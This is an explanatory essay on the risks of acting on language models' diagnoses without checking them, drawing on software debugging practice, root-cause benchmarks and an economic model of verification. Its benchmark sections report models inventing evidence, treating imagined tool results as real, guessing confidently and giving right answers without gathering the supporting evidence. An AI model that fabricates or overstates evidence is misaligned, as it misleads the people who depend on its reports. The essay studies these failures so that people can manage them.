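# Unverified AI-assisted delegation in expert work: what it costs to rely on language models for tasks that require investigation

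## What does it mean to delegate an investigation without checking the result?

Unverified delegation means giving a task to a language model and then acting on the result, or passing it on, without checking it against evidence. A doctor can do this with a diagnosis, and an analyst can do it with an explanation for a fall in sales. It is easiest to observe in software engineering, because teams keep dated records of their changes and of many of the failures that follow.

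A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text or code in reply to a request. A chatbot is a language model used through conversation. It has only the information about a case that the user types or pastes in, plus whatever it can look up. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Mark Williamson, chief technology officer of Undo, which sells debugging tools, adds in SE Radio's *Mark Williamson on AI-Assisted Debugging* that an agent chooses which tools to run and adjusts to the results. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes the move from chatbots to agents as the big step in a developer's use of AI. Developers begin by asking ChatGPT questions, he says, and later hand the writing of code to agents.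 This step matters a good deal for an investigation because an agent can gather evidence that the user didn't think to supply.

### How a change reaches users

Most software repairs begin with a bug report. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, says a report should give the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce the fault. An engineer then looks for the cause, edits the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Automated tests run on the change, and a colleague normally reviews it before the team merges it. Google's *Testing for Reliability* points out that a test that blocks a faulty release at this stage keeps the bug from reaching users. Once merged, the change goes to production, the live system that users depend on. A failure or serious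 degradation there is called an incident, and one common response is a revert, which undoes the merged change.

A reviewer who sees the old code, the new code and the author's account of why the change is needed can judge whether the code does what the author intends. Without repeating the investigation, though, the reviewer usually has to trust that the author found the right cause. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, complains of engineers who send colleagues large, untested, AI-written pull requests and expect review to handle the rest. Agents now write the explanations too. Most changes to Willison's own projects arrive as pull requests that agents open, and Willison (2026) rates the agents as great at describing them. A clear and confident description was already weak evidence that somebody had understood the problem, and it is weaker now that an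 agent may have written it.

### Why an investigation is different

For some tasks, people can judge the output using material they already have, though their checks can miss errors. Anyone who reads both languages can compare a translation with the original, and a programmer can run a good set of tests on a function that sorts a list.

To investigate is to find out what is true of a particular case by gathering evidence and ruling out rival explanations. The kind of investigation software engineers do most is root cause analysis, which traces a failure back to the fault that started it. In an investigation, the answer depends on facts that nobody has collected when the question comes up, and reading the answer carefully will not supply them.

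Google's handbook describes the work as a loop. The engineer starts from the problem report, examines measurements and logs (a program's running record of its own operations), and forms hypotheses about the cause. The engineer then tests each hypothesis by comparing it with the observed state of the system, or by changing the system in a controlled way and observing the result. A good test rules some hypotheses in and others out. In a serious outage, the engineer should first get the system working as well as it can, while preserving the evidence, and only then look for the cause.

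In one of the handbook's cases, a customer of App Engine, Google's service for hosting applications, reported that its application had become slow. Response times had risen nearly tenfold, and processor time and the number of running processes had nearly quadrupled. The usual explanations for this pattern are a rise in traffic or a change in configuration, but the engineers could rule out both. Traffic had spiked briefly, but the slowness continued for days afterwards. The trouble began on a Saturday, when no changes were under way, and the most recent releases had finished days before. A fault in the shared service should also have slowed other applications on the same infrastructure, and none of them had slowed. Someone with no access to the system could have named the two usual explanations in a few seconds, but ruling them out required dates, graphs and a comparison with the other applications.

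The decisive evidence is often in a different place from the complaint. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for agents that do root cause analysis, describes a fault in a train-ticketing application in which the user reports only that a payment failed. To find the cause, an agent has to look up which other services the payment service depends on, pick out the order service and request its logs, which show the database rejecting new data. The benchmark also scores the evidence separately from the answer, because two agents can return the same correct diagnosis when only one of them has collected the observations that justify it. An engineer who receives only the diagnosis cannot tell whether the agent collected those observations.

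Wrong answers can be just as hard to spot. Williamson lists several qualities of a good answer from a language model: an authoritative tone, the right terminology, examples cited from the user's own code, and truth. He says any of them can be missing, and truth is one of the hard ones to keep. Williamson sells a product that supplies models with recordings of what a program did, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but the point does not depend on the product. A reader can see the first three qualities in the text but can't see whether the answer is true. *Why Programs Fail*, a textbook on debugging, opens its chapter *Scientific Debugging* with a guru who looks at the code, asks "Did you try X?" and turns out to be right. A chatbot's reply to a pasted error often takes the same form, but the chatbot may have seen only one line of the program, while the guru has looked at the program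 and has experience to draw on.

### Four ways of working

An engineer who needs to explain a fault can do the whole investigation alone. This is slow, and the result is limited by the engineer's skill, but the person who writes the pull request knows what evidence there is.

An engineer who asks a model for hypotheses still does the investigation. The model suggests causes or places to look, and the engineer checks them. The computer company Oxide recommends roughly this in its policy on language models. It advises staff not to rely on a model to debug a problem, but sees a use for one as a talking "rubber duck", after the programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a toy and noticing the answer as they talk. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes, since nobody acts on it before checking the evidence.

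In verified delegation, the model does the investigation or writes the repair, and a person then checks the result. Verification means working to find out whether the output is correct, not just reading it to see whether it seems plausible. A quick check catches the obvious errors. A deeper one may require redoing the analysis independently, comparing it with an outside source or consulting a specialist, and each further step tends to take more effort than the last.

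In unverified delegation, a person may read the output and even improve its wording, but does nothing that would reveal a false diagnosis. The result may be workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but does not advance the task, so the recipient must repair it. The result may also be a correct fix, since skipping the check does not make an answer wrong. People who regularly skip the check will often suffer no harm from it.

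Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put working alone, verified delegation and what they call pure delegation into a single formula. Let *w* be the chance that the worker succeeds alone, *a* the chance that the AI succeeds, and *c* the chance that the worker's check catches an AI error. A worker who catches an error redoes the task from scratch. The chance of success for a delegated task is then

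*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*.

In one illustration, the three authors use hypothetical values of 0.75 for *w* and 0.65 for *a*. Delegating with no check (*c* = 0) succeeds 65% of the time, worse than working alone. A check that catches half of the errors raises the figure to 78%, and one that catches all of them raises it to 91%. Delegation becomes better than working alone once the check catches about 38% of the errors. The same AI can therefore lower or raise the success rate, depending on what share of its errors the user catches. The formula makes the optimistic assumption that a worker who has just read a wrong answer redoes the task as well as one who never saw it. It also leaves out the time and effort of checking, which the authors treat separately and which give even a rational worker a reason to skip the check.

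### A constructed example

The following case is invented, but its mechanism is well documented.

An online shop's order page calls an orders service, which reads from a database. The database can handle 2,000 queries per second and normally receives 600. An employee releases a new sales report that scans the entire orders table, which leaves capacity for only 500 other queries per second. Queries pile up, and the order page's requests time out after two seconds. The engineer on duty copies the error message into a chatbot and asks how to fix it. The reply includes code to retry the call up to three times, on the grounds that timeouts often come from brief network faults. The engineer pastes the code into a pull request titled "Make order lookups resilient to transient timeouts". The tests pass, a reviewer finds the code tidy, and the change is in production within the hour.

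Each failing lookup now produces up to four calls to the orders service. That service's database library already tries each query up to three times, so one customer's click can cause twelve database queries instead of three. At 600 clicks per second, the worst case rises from 1,800 queries per second to 7,200. In the evening someone finds the sales report and switches it off, which restores the database's capacity to 2,000 queries per second. That would have been enough for the worst case before the pull request, but now the retries alone can keep the database overloaded. The incident continues until the team reverts the change or turns most customers away.

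At every stage there was evidence that would have stopped this, and nobody looked at it.

| Stage | Evidence within reach | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the error | Graphs of the database's load and response times | A saturated database and no network fault |
| Asking the chatbot | The log of the afternoon's releases | A new report, live minutes before the first timeout |
| Writing the change | Documentation of the database library | Three attempts per call already in place |
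| Testing | A test against a slow database, in place of one with a single failed call | Many more queries and no more successful lookups |
| Review | A question to the author: how do we know these timeouts are transient? | No evidence for the claim in the title |
| After release | The same database graphs | Queries climbing while completed orders stayed flat |

Most of these checks take minutes, and they are ordinary practice. Google's handbook recommends recent changes as a productive place to start, because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. The library's three attempts are realistic. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same default for its client software, although that software also has a quota that stops retries when they keep failing, which the invented library lacks. The weak test is realistic too. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*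 (2024), a study of retry code, describes such code as commonly under-tested and therefore prone to let problems reach production.

Looking at the graphs would not have guaranteed the right answer. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns that an overloaded service shows many secondary symptoms that can look like the root cause, and that engineers can mistake a high retry rate for just a symptom when it is making the overload worse. The chapter also describes a case like the invented one, in which three layers of software each make four attempts, so one user action becomes 64 attempts on the database.

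The chatbot's advice to retry is sound in some situations. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries a powerful way to survive rare or passing failures. It also calls them "selfish", because each one takes more of the server's time to improve one client's chances. When overload is the cause, retries can prolong the trouble long after the original fault has gone. Amazon's rule is to retry "only when we observe that the dependency is healthy", and the engineer in the example had not checked whether it was.

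Whether a system recovers from an overload can depend on small differences in capacity and traffic. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) ran a replicated database at about 6,200 successful requests per second, with clients that waited three seconds and then retried up to four times. When they cut the main machine's processor capacity by 78% for ten seconds, the system recovered soon afterwards. When they cut it by 80%, the system never recovered during the run. Attempted requests rose to about 20,000 per second, while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 per second. Shortening the cut by one second, or starting with about 30% less traffic, prevented the collapse. The retry code was identical in all four runs. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a single server that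 handles 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. Its queue was still full ten minutes after a temporary surge, but the system recovered quickly when they held arrivals down to 8 per second. Even an expert reading the pull request could not have determined whether the retries were safe without similar figures for the shop's own database.

Engineers made this mistake before language models were available. Retries, or repeated requests, sustained more than half of the outages that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues collected from public incident reports. In June 2014, storage servers at Amazon's SimpleDB service overloaded a locking service with retries and then stopped retrying. The engineers blamed the slow recovery on the servers having stopped, and decided that the servers should keep retrying in future, which can make an overload worse. About a year later, another Amazon database, DynamoDB,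 had a similar outage in which the storage servers kept retrying.

The mistake in the shop was therefore skipping the check, and the use of AI was incidental. Oxide's policy likewise encourages engineers to use language models, but it holds them responsible for whatever the models produce and requires them to review generated code before asking anyone else to. The engineer on duty could have given the same chatbot the database graphs and the release log, asked for possible causes, and paused the sales report to see whether the timeouts stopped. The engineer would have used AI more, and the retries would probably never have been written.

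## How well do language models investigate?

An error message is a symptom, and most symptoms have several possible causes. When an engineer gives a language model only the error message, the model tends to suggest the causes that most often accompany it in the model's training text. These guesses are reasonable, and an experienced engineer who had seen only the same message would make similar ones.

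In an invented example, brief network faults cause 60% of a company's timeouts, an overloaded database causes 30% and a wrong setting causes 10%. Someone who sees only the error message does best by always blaming the network, which is right in 60% of cases but misses every database overload. If a graph showing a saturated database appears in 90% of overloads and 5% of other cases, seeing that graph raises the chance of an overload from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%. A more capable model that has only the error message can't make this inference, because the evidence that distinguishes the causes is in the graph.

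### Diagnosis from a written summary

Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, tested models in roughly this position. They collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The engineers who handled the incidents wrote the reports, nearly all of which give the cause. The researchers removed the sentences that revealed the cause and had GPT-4.1 condense the rest. They then gave eight models a title and a short summary, with no logs or tools, and asked for the root cause and the repair. Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, and the other six were smaller models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families.

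The researchers themselves also read a sample of the answers from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The sample covered the same 125 incidents for each model, or 375 answers in total. The researchers judged 99 of them (26.4%) correct, but only seven of those matched the documented cause precisely. The three models hardly differed, with 32 to 34 correct answers each. The models declined to name a cause in just 16 cases and gave a wrong cause in the other 260.

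The task may be unfair, because for some incidents probably nobody could name the cause from the summary alone. Tran and colleagues did not measure how many causes an engineer could name from the same summaries. But a person who pastes a short description into a chatbot gives it the same kind of task.

One of the incidents shows what the wrong answers look like. For five and a half hours on 18 July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could open support cases but could not attach files to them. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, a component that spreads incoming requests across servers. The model answered that the upload function had failed, probably because of "an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This covers most of the places where an upload might fail, but not the load balancer. The model suggested "identifying the root cause" and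 implementing a fix, whereas Google's engineers had switched off attachments and rolled back the configuration change.

This answer still scored well on the automatic measures. One of them, BLEU-4, counts how many sequences of one to four words in the answer also appear in the reference answer. Tran and colleagues point out that engineers often describe a cause as "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B is the fault. The summary already contains A, so a model that repeats A but gets B wrong shares much of its wording with the reference answer.

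An invented example shows the effect. The reference is "File uploads failed due to a load balancer configuration change". The wrong answer "File uploads failed due to a database error" shares six of its eight words and three of its five four-word sequences with the reference. The right answer "Somebody altered settings on the load balancer" shares two of its seven words and none of its four-word sequences.

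The researchers also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context and should be less sensitive to phrasing. For root causes, each of the eight models averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 for its top answer on each of the five systems. BLEU-4 scores ranged from 0 to 3.1 on the same scale. People who read the answers found about a quarter of them correct, so a BERTScore near 80 is evidently a poor indicator of whether a model found the cause. Earlier research on incident reports relied heavily on measures of this kind, so its more encouraging results deserve some caution.

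When GPT-4.1 was shown five similar past incidents before each new one, its BERTScore rose by about one point at most on Azure, Google Cloud and GitHub. Past incidents add to the model's general knowledge of incidents and can suggest a hypothesis, but they contain no observations of the system that has just failed.

### What changes when a model can look

Wang and colleagues let their models collect evidence. Their benchmark, Cloud-OpsBench, contains 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications: OnlineBoutique, a shop made of 11 services, and TrainTicket, a booking system made of 41. Both run on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts the many programs in a cloud application. The researchers caused each fault in a live system, confirmed that it had taken effect, and recorded what twelve diagnostic tools would return. The tools can, for example, list components,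 fetch logs, test connections or read source code. An agent receives a user's complaint and decides which tool to use on which component, for up to 20 steps. Because the tools replay recorded results, all agents investigate the same incidents.

At the end, the agent must name both the faulty component and the type of fault. The eleven models did so correctly in 59% of cases on average for the shop and 49% for the booking system. The best scores were 78% on the shop, from the Chinese model GLM-5.1, and 68% on the booking system, from GPT-5. The agents chose from lists of permitted components and fault types, which is easier than writing a diagnosis without such lists. The faults and models also differ from those in CloudIR-Bench, so the gap between these scores and that benchmark's 26.4% is not an exact measure of how much tools help, although the scores with tools are higher, as expected.

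In the shop, locating the faulty component was easier than identifying the type of fault. GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases and the right type of fault in 69%. The pattern was sometimes reversed in the booking system, where Qwen3.5-Plus identified the type of fault in 79% of cases and the component in 67%. When a shared database fails, the error often appears in the logs of a service that uses it, so an agent can recognise a database failure and still attribute it to the wrong component.

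The software around the model also matters. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and then inside Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, with a limit of 50 tool calls in each. On the booking system, Codex raised accuracy from 55% to 67% and the share of investigations that collected all the required evidence from 38% to 81%, while using about 60% more text per case. OpenCode, a similar program, used far more text than Codex and did slightly worse. Two companies that use the same model can get investigations of quite different quality.

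The researchers also gave agents the records of three successful investigations of problems with similar symptoms. Averaged over three models, accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the booking system. Similar symptoms can have different causes, and an agent has to choose its precedents before it knows the cause, so a past success may lead it to check the wrong things.

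### Right answers without the evidence

To score the evidence in Cloud-OpsBench, the researchers listed the facts that a complete investigation of each fault has to establish, and every tool result that would establish each fact. They call this structure an evidence graph.

In one case, the shop's currency service had nowhere to send requests. In Kubernetes, a service finds the running copies of its program by their labels. This service was looking for copies labeled "currencyservice" and "production", but the copies lacked the "production" label. A complete investigation must show that the service has no copies available and that the labels don't match. The agent can show the mismatch by reading the application's configuration file, which contains both sets of labels, or by checking which labels the service looks for and which the copies carry.

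The score takes an average where the investigation needs every part, and the better result where the agent has a choice. Suppose an agent finds that no copies are available and looks up the labels the service wants, but never checks the labels on the copies. It gets 1 for the missing copies. For the mismatch, it gets nothing for the configuration file it did not open and ½ for making one of the two look-ups, and the better of these is ½. Its coverage is

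(1 + max(0, ½)) / 2 = 0.75.

Evidence closure is a stricter measure, equal to 1 if the agent met every requirement and 0 otherwise. This agent scores 0, even if its diagnosis is right. An agent can take extra steps to explore without lowering its score on either measure.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis in 68% of cases on each system, but often without complete evidence. It lacked part of the evidence for about half of its correct diagnoses for the shop (33.1% of all the shop's cases) and more than four in ten for the booking system (29.4% of all its cases). In one case from the benchmark, response times in the shop's product catalogue had risen from 2 milliseconds to about 4,000. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code, but it had never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

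This standard may seem too demanding, since an engineer who finds a log entry that identifies the fault may reasonably stop there. The researchers therefore read 100 investigations by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B that had reached the right diagnosis without closure. In 73, the agent had found a revealing error message but stopped before tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence was still ambiguous and the agent had in effect guessed. In the other five, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not anticipated. If GPT-5 alone followed the same pattern, guesses would make up about 7% of its results on the shop, and most of the gap would come from stopping early. Stopping early is less serious than guessing, but it leaves whoever makes the repair without confirmation of which setting or line of code to change.

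A model can also gather all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did this in 21.7% of the shop's cases.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied how models get from evidence to a diagnosis. They tested six models with downloadable weights on 300 faults from two systems, varying the models' instructions and inputs over 48,000 runs. The models received alerts that the researchers had already extracted from the raw data, and a description of how the system's parts depend on each other. Each model could offer three hypotheses. At best, one of the three was correct in 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing.

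From a sample of the models' reasoning, the researchers identified sixteen types of failure, which they sorted into three groups.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming causal links that nothing supports; relying on too little evidence; fixing on one hypothesis too early; using fallacious logic; contradicting earlier statements |
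| Diagnosis | Misreading a measurement; taking the component that shows the symptom for its source; singling out one copy of a service without evidence; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| Conduct of the investigation | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating in circles; repeating steps without progress; miscalculating |

Four of these failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one hypothesis, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a contradicted belief. When one of them was present, the model's accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. A hard case could produce both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer, so this doesn't prove that the failure caused the error. A second limitation is that GPT-5 labelled the failures in the 3,073 records of reasoning,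 though two of the researchers checked 30 records and agreed closely with its labels.

Human investigators make most of these mistakes too. The mistakes are hard to see in a summary of the diagnosis, which can leave out the hypotheses the model never considered or the log entry it ignored.

In this study, tools hardly improved the diagnoses. On the smaller system, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) scored 36% when it received all the information at once, 35% when it could use tools as it reasoned, and 30% when it first had to draw up a plan. The set-up explains much of this apparent conflict with the case for tools. Every version of the test began with the alerts, and the tools mostly let the model explore relationships between components, which the version without tools received as text. An agent in Cloud-OpsBench starts with a complaint and has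 to fetch nearly everything else, so its tools supply evidence that it would otherwise lack.

Riddell and colleagues found that withholding the alerts about calls between services often made models more accurate. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models concentrated on them and neglected rarer, more useful signals. Removing the alerts drawn from measurements, however, made models worse at locating the fault, and removing those drawn from logs made them worse at identifying its type. An engineer who pastes an entire log into a chatbot may therefore get a worse answer than one who selects from it, although selecting well requires some idea of what matters.

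### How far these results apply to today's models

AI has improved quickly enough that the age of the models affects how to read all three studies.

| Study | Models tested | Evidence available | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | Llama 3.2 and 3.3, Qwen 3 in two sizes, Command R+, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 | Prepared alerts and a description of the system | At best 36% and 9%, with three hypotheses allowed |
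| Tran and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and six smaller models | A title and a summary | 26% across three models, not including GPT-5.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five Qwen models | Twelve diagnostic tools | At best 78% and 68% |

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and none of them appears in the table. The best-known measure of the newer models' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, then fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour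 horizon can do half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original measurements showed it doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the original pace, the horizon would have doubled about four times since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A current model in a good agent program would very probably do better on Cloud-OpsBench than any of the eleven models that Wang and colleagues tested.

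Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, attributes this to developers training models by rewarding success, which works well where a program can recognise success and badly where success is vague or slow to appear. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the tasks, so it is a poor guide to when a person can stop checking.

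Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They argue that such tasks resemble real work better than most benchmarks do because a model has to gather context for itself.

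*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests with newer models. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as an investigation does, so a high general ranking is weak evidence that a model can investigate well without supervision.

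The index combines many benchmarks, so the overall score can hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score of the models compared, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but scores lower than Fable 5.1 on software engineering, with 164 to 167.

A strong model may also guess when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions in AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer. Scores range from 0% for a model that always declines in these cases to 100% for one that always guesses.

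A model with a high share can still give few wrong answers, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest. If all the guesses are wrong, both answer 6% of all questions incorrectly. The test also measures memory for facts, and a model that declines to guess at a fact may still overstate a diagnosis. But when a model with a high share lacks the answer to a question, its response will usually give no warning of that.

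### Which investigations models do well

Models now do well when the system's output includes something close to the cause and the agent can access it. Wang and colleagues sorted the faults by difficulty before the test. The easy ones leave direct clues, such as a message that a program's image could not be downloaded or an explicit database error. GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults in the booking system and 89% of the medium ones, which often require evidence from several components.

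Current models are also well suited to bugs that an agent can reproduce. The agent can change the code, run the failing test again and see whether the change worked. METR finds the fastest progress on this kind of task, and the test result gives the engineer evidence that does not depend on the model's explanation. Passing the test shows only that the change works under the test's conditions, which was the weakness of the retry code in the online shop.

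Slowdowns that spread through a system are much harder to diagnose. In the booking system's hard cases, the researchers overloaded processors or disrupted the network, and the affected services could still look healthy. GPT-5 diagnosed none of these faults correctly, and the best of the eleven models diagnosed 29%. On the shop's hard cases, which also include defects in the code, GLM-5.1 reached 58%. Newer models have probably raised these figures, but the evidence itself makes these faults difficult to diagnose. Many services slow down together, and several mechanisms produce the same graphs, so the agent has to find an observation that distinguishes between those mechanisms.

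A chatbot with only a description of the fault is in the weakest position, and better models will help it least. A stronger model will be able to list more possible causes, and it may help by prompting the user for the missing graph. Until someone supplies the graph, it can do little more than rank the causes by how common they are.

Models are also less reliable when a task requires them to notice something nobody asked about. Surge AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers and so gains from showing where models fall short, gives a tax example in *DAYJOB* (2026). A client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit, but it did not mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale were delayed beyond the end of August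 2027.

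## Why would a competent person pass on work they have not checked?

Checking a model's diagnosis can take an engineer an hour that no manager will notice. If the diagnosis is wrong, much of the harm falls on the reviewer, the customers and the employer. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the engineer even when it is bad for the company. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang and colleagues work out mathematically when this happens. They assume a worker who knows exactly how often the AI errs and weighs every downside correctly. Even this worker sometimes passes on unchecked answers that leave the employer worse off than without AI.

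### What the worker and the employer stand to gain

The worker chooses a delegation level, *d*, and a verification effort, *s*, each from 0 to 1. The delegation level is the probability that the worker gives the task to the AI instead of doing it by hand. Verification effort measures how thoroughly the worker checks the AI's answer.

A detection function, *c*(*s*), gives the chance that this effort catches an error when the AI has made one. With no effort the worker catches nothing, and each further bit of effort adds less than the last. The main example uses

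*c*(*s*) = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2*rs*),

where *r* is the worker's verification reliability, or skill at finding the AI's errors. At full effort, a worker with a reliability of 0.15 catches 23% of errors and one with a reliability of 2 catches 80%.

Let *w* and *a* again be the chances that the worker and the AI succeed alone, and let *m* be the cost to the worker, in time and effort, of doing the task by hand. The chance of success is

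*p* = (1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*(*s*) × *w*],

and the worker's total cost is

*k* = (1 − *d*) × *m* + *d* × [*s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*(*s*) × *m*].

A worker who delegates a task spends effort on checking the result and on redoing the task when the check finds an error. In the example, the AI itself is free.

The worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears the whole cost. The employer, which the paper calls the institution, gains 14, loses 12 and bears 30% of the worker's cost, for instance by paying more for heavier work. Their returns are

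worker: 8*p* − 6(1 − *p*) − *k* = 14*p* − 6 − *k*

employer: 14*p* − 12(1 − *p*) − 0.3*k* = 26*p* − 12 − 0.3*k*.

The units are arbitrary, and Huang and colleagues picked the values to make the effects easy to see. Relative to the cost of effort, success matters about six times as much to this employer as to the worker.

### A weak checker and a strong one

This example uses the earlier success rates of 75% for the worker and 65% for the AI, and assumes that doing the task by hand takes the worker effort worth 3. Working by hand gives the worker 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 3 = 1.5 and the employer 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.9 = 6.6. Delegating without a check gives the worker 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1 and the employer 26 × 0.65 − 12 = 4.9. By delegating, the worker loses 1.4 from the lower chance of success but saves 3 in effort. The employer loses 2.6 from the same drop in success and saves only 0.9.

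Whether the worker checks depends on how much they gain by catching an error. Redoing a failed task brings the worker 14 × 0.75 − 3 = 7.5 on average, and the AI fails 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 7.5 = 2.625 per task. The worker therefore chooses the effort *s* that maximizes 2.625 × *c*(*s*) − *s*.

At the start, each unit of effort raises the chance of detection by 2*r*, where *r* is the checker's reliability. The worker gains 5.25*r* from that unit, minus 1 for the effort. For a weak checker with a reliability of 0.15, the gain is 0.79, which is less than the 1 subtracted for effort. Later effort achieves even less, so this worker does not check at all. Checking becomes worthwhile at a reliability of about 0.19.

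For a strong checker with a reliability of 2, the first effort brings in 10.5 per unit. This worker goes on until a little more effort costs as much as it gains:

2.625 × 4 / (1 + 4*s*)² = 1.

So 1 + 4*s* is the square root of 10.5, or 3.24, and *s* is 0.56. The check catches 1 − 1/3.24, or 69%, of the AI's errors. The chance of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.691 × 0.75 = 0.8315, and the cost is 0.56 + 0.35 × 0.691 × 3 = 1.29.

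| Way of working | Success | Worker's cost | Return to worker | Return to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 3 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegation without a check (the weak checker's choice) | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegation with a check (the strong checker's choice) | 83% | 1.29 | 4.35 | 9.23 |

Both workers are equally good at the task. They differ only in how well they find errors in someone else's answer, and that determines whether the employer gains or loses from the AI. Ordering the weak checker to check as hard as possible would raise the employer's return to 6.1, still less than the 6.6 from manual work. Workers with a reliability between 0.19 and about 0.37 choose to check, but the employer still does worse than it did without the AI. A reliability of 2 is high by the paper's standards, since its charts stop at 1, where the employer gets 8.4.

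### Why small differences can change behaviour abruptly

For a given amount of checking, the return from mixing manual work and delegation is a weighted average of the returns from each. The weak checker gets 1.5 by hand and 3.1 by delegating, so delegating half the time gives 2.3. A mixture cannot beat the better of the two, so the worker delegates either everything or nothing.

In the example, the weak checker prefers to do the task by hand as long as the effort required is below 1.4. Above 1.4, the same worker delegates everything and checks nothing. At that point the employer's return falls from about 7.1 to 4.9, although the worker's abilities have barely changed.

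Getting better at checking can cause a similar jump. A fast worker, for whom the task costs only 1, does it by hand until reliability reaches 0.35. The worker then switches to delegation and checks with an effort of about 0.75, and the employer's return drops from 7.2 to 7.0. The worker can now check well enough to make delegation convenient, but the quality is still lower than when the worker did the task by hand.

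In this example, the change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual, with effort rising from zero as reliability increases. Huang and colleagues find that effort also jumps at this transition if the first bit of checking achieves little or is hard to do. This is often true of investigations. An engineer may have to get access to a system, find the right graph and learn to read it before the check reveals anything.

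*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model reviewed drafts written by another Claude model and could look up as many as nine lines to verify them. In 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either none or all nine, switching from none to all as the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. The reviewer was following arithmetic in its prompt, so the experiment mainly shows how a reviewer would behave if it strictly followed such a calculation, and it is no direct evidence about people.

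People probably change less sharply. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of the delegation level, workers near the switching point delegate part of the time. In the weak checker's case, delegation then goes from zero to full as the cost of manual work rises from 1.4 to 1.6.

### How a better AI can lower the employer's return

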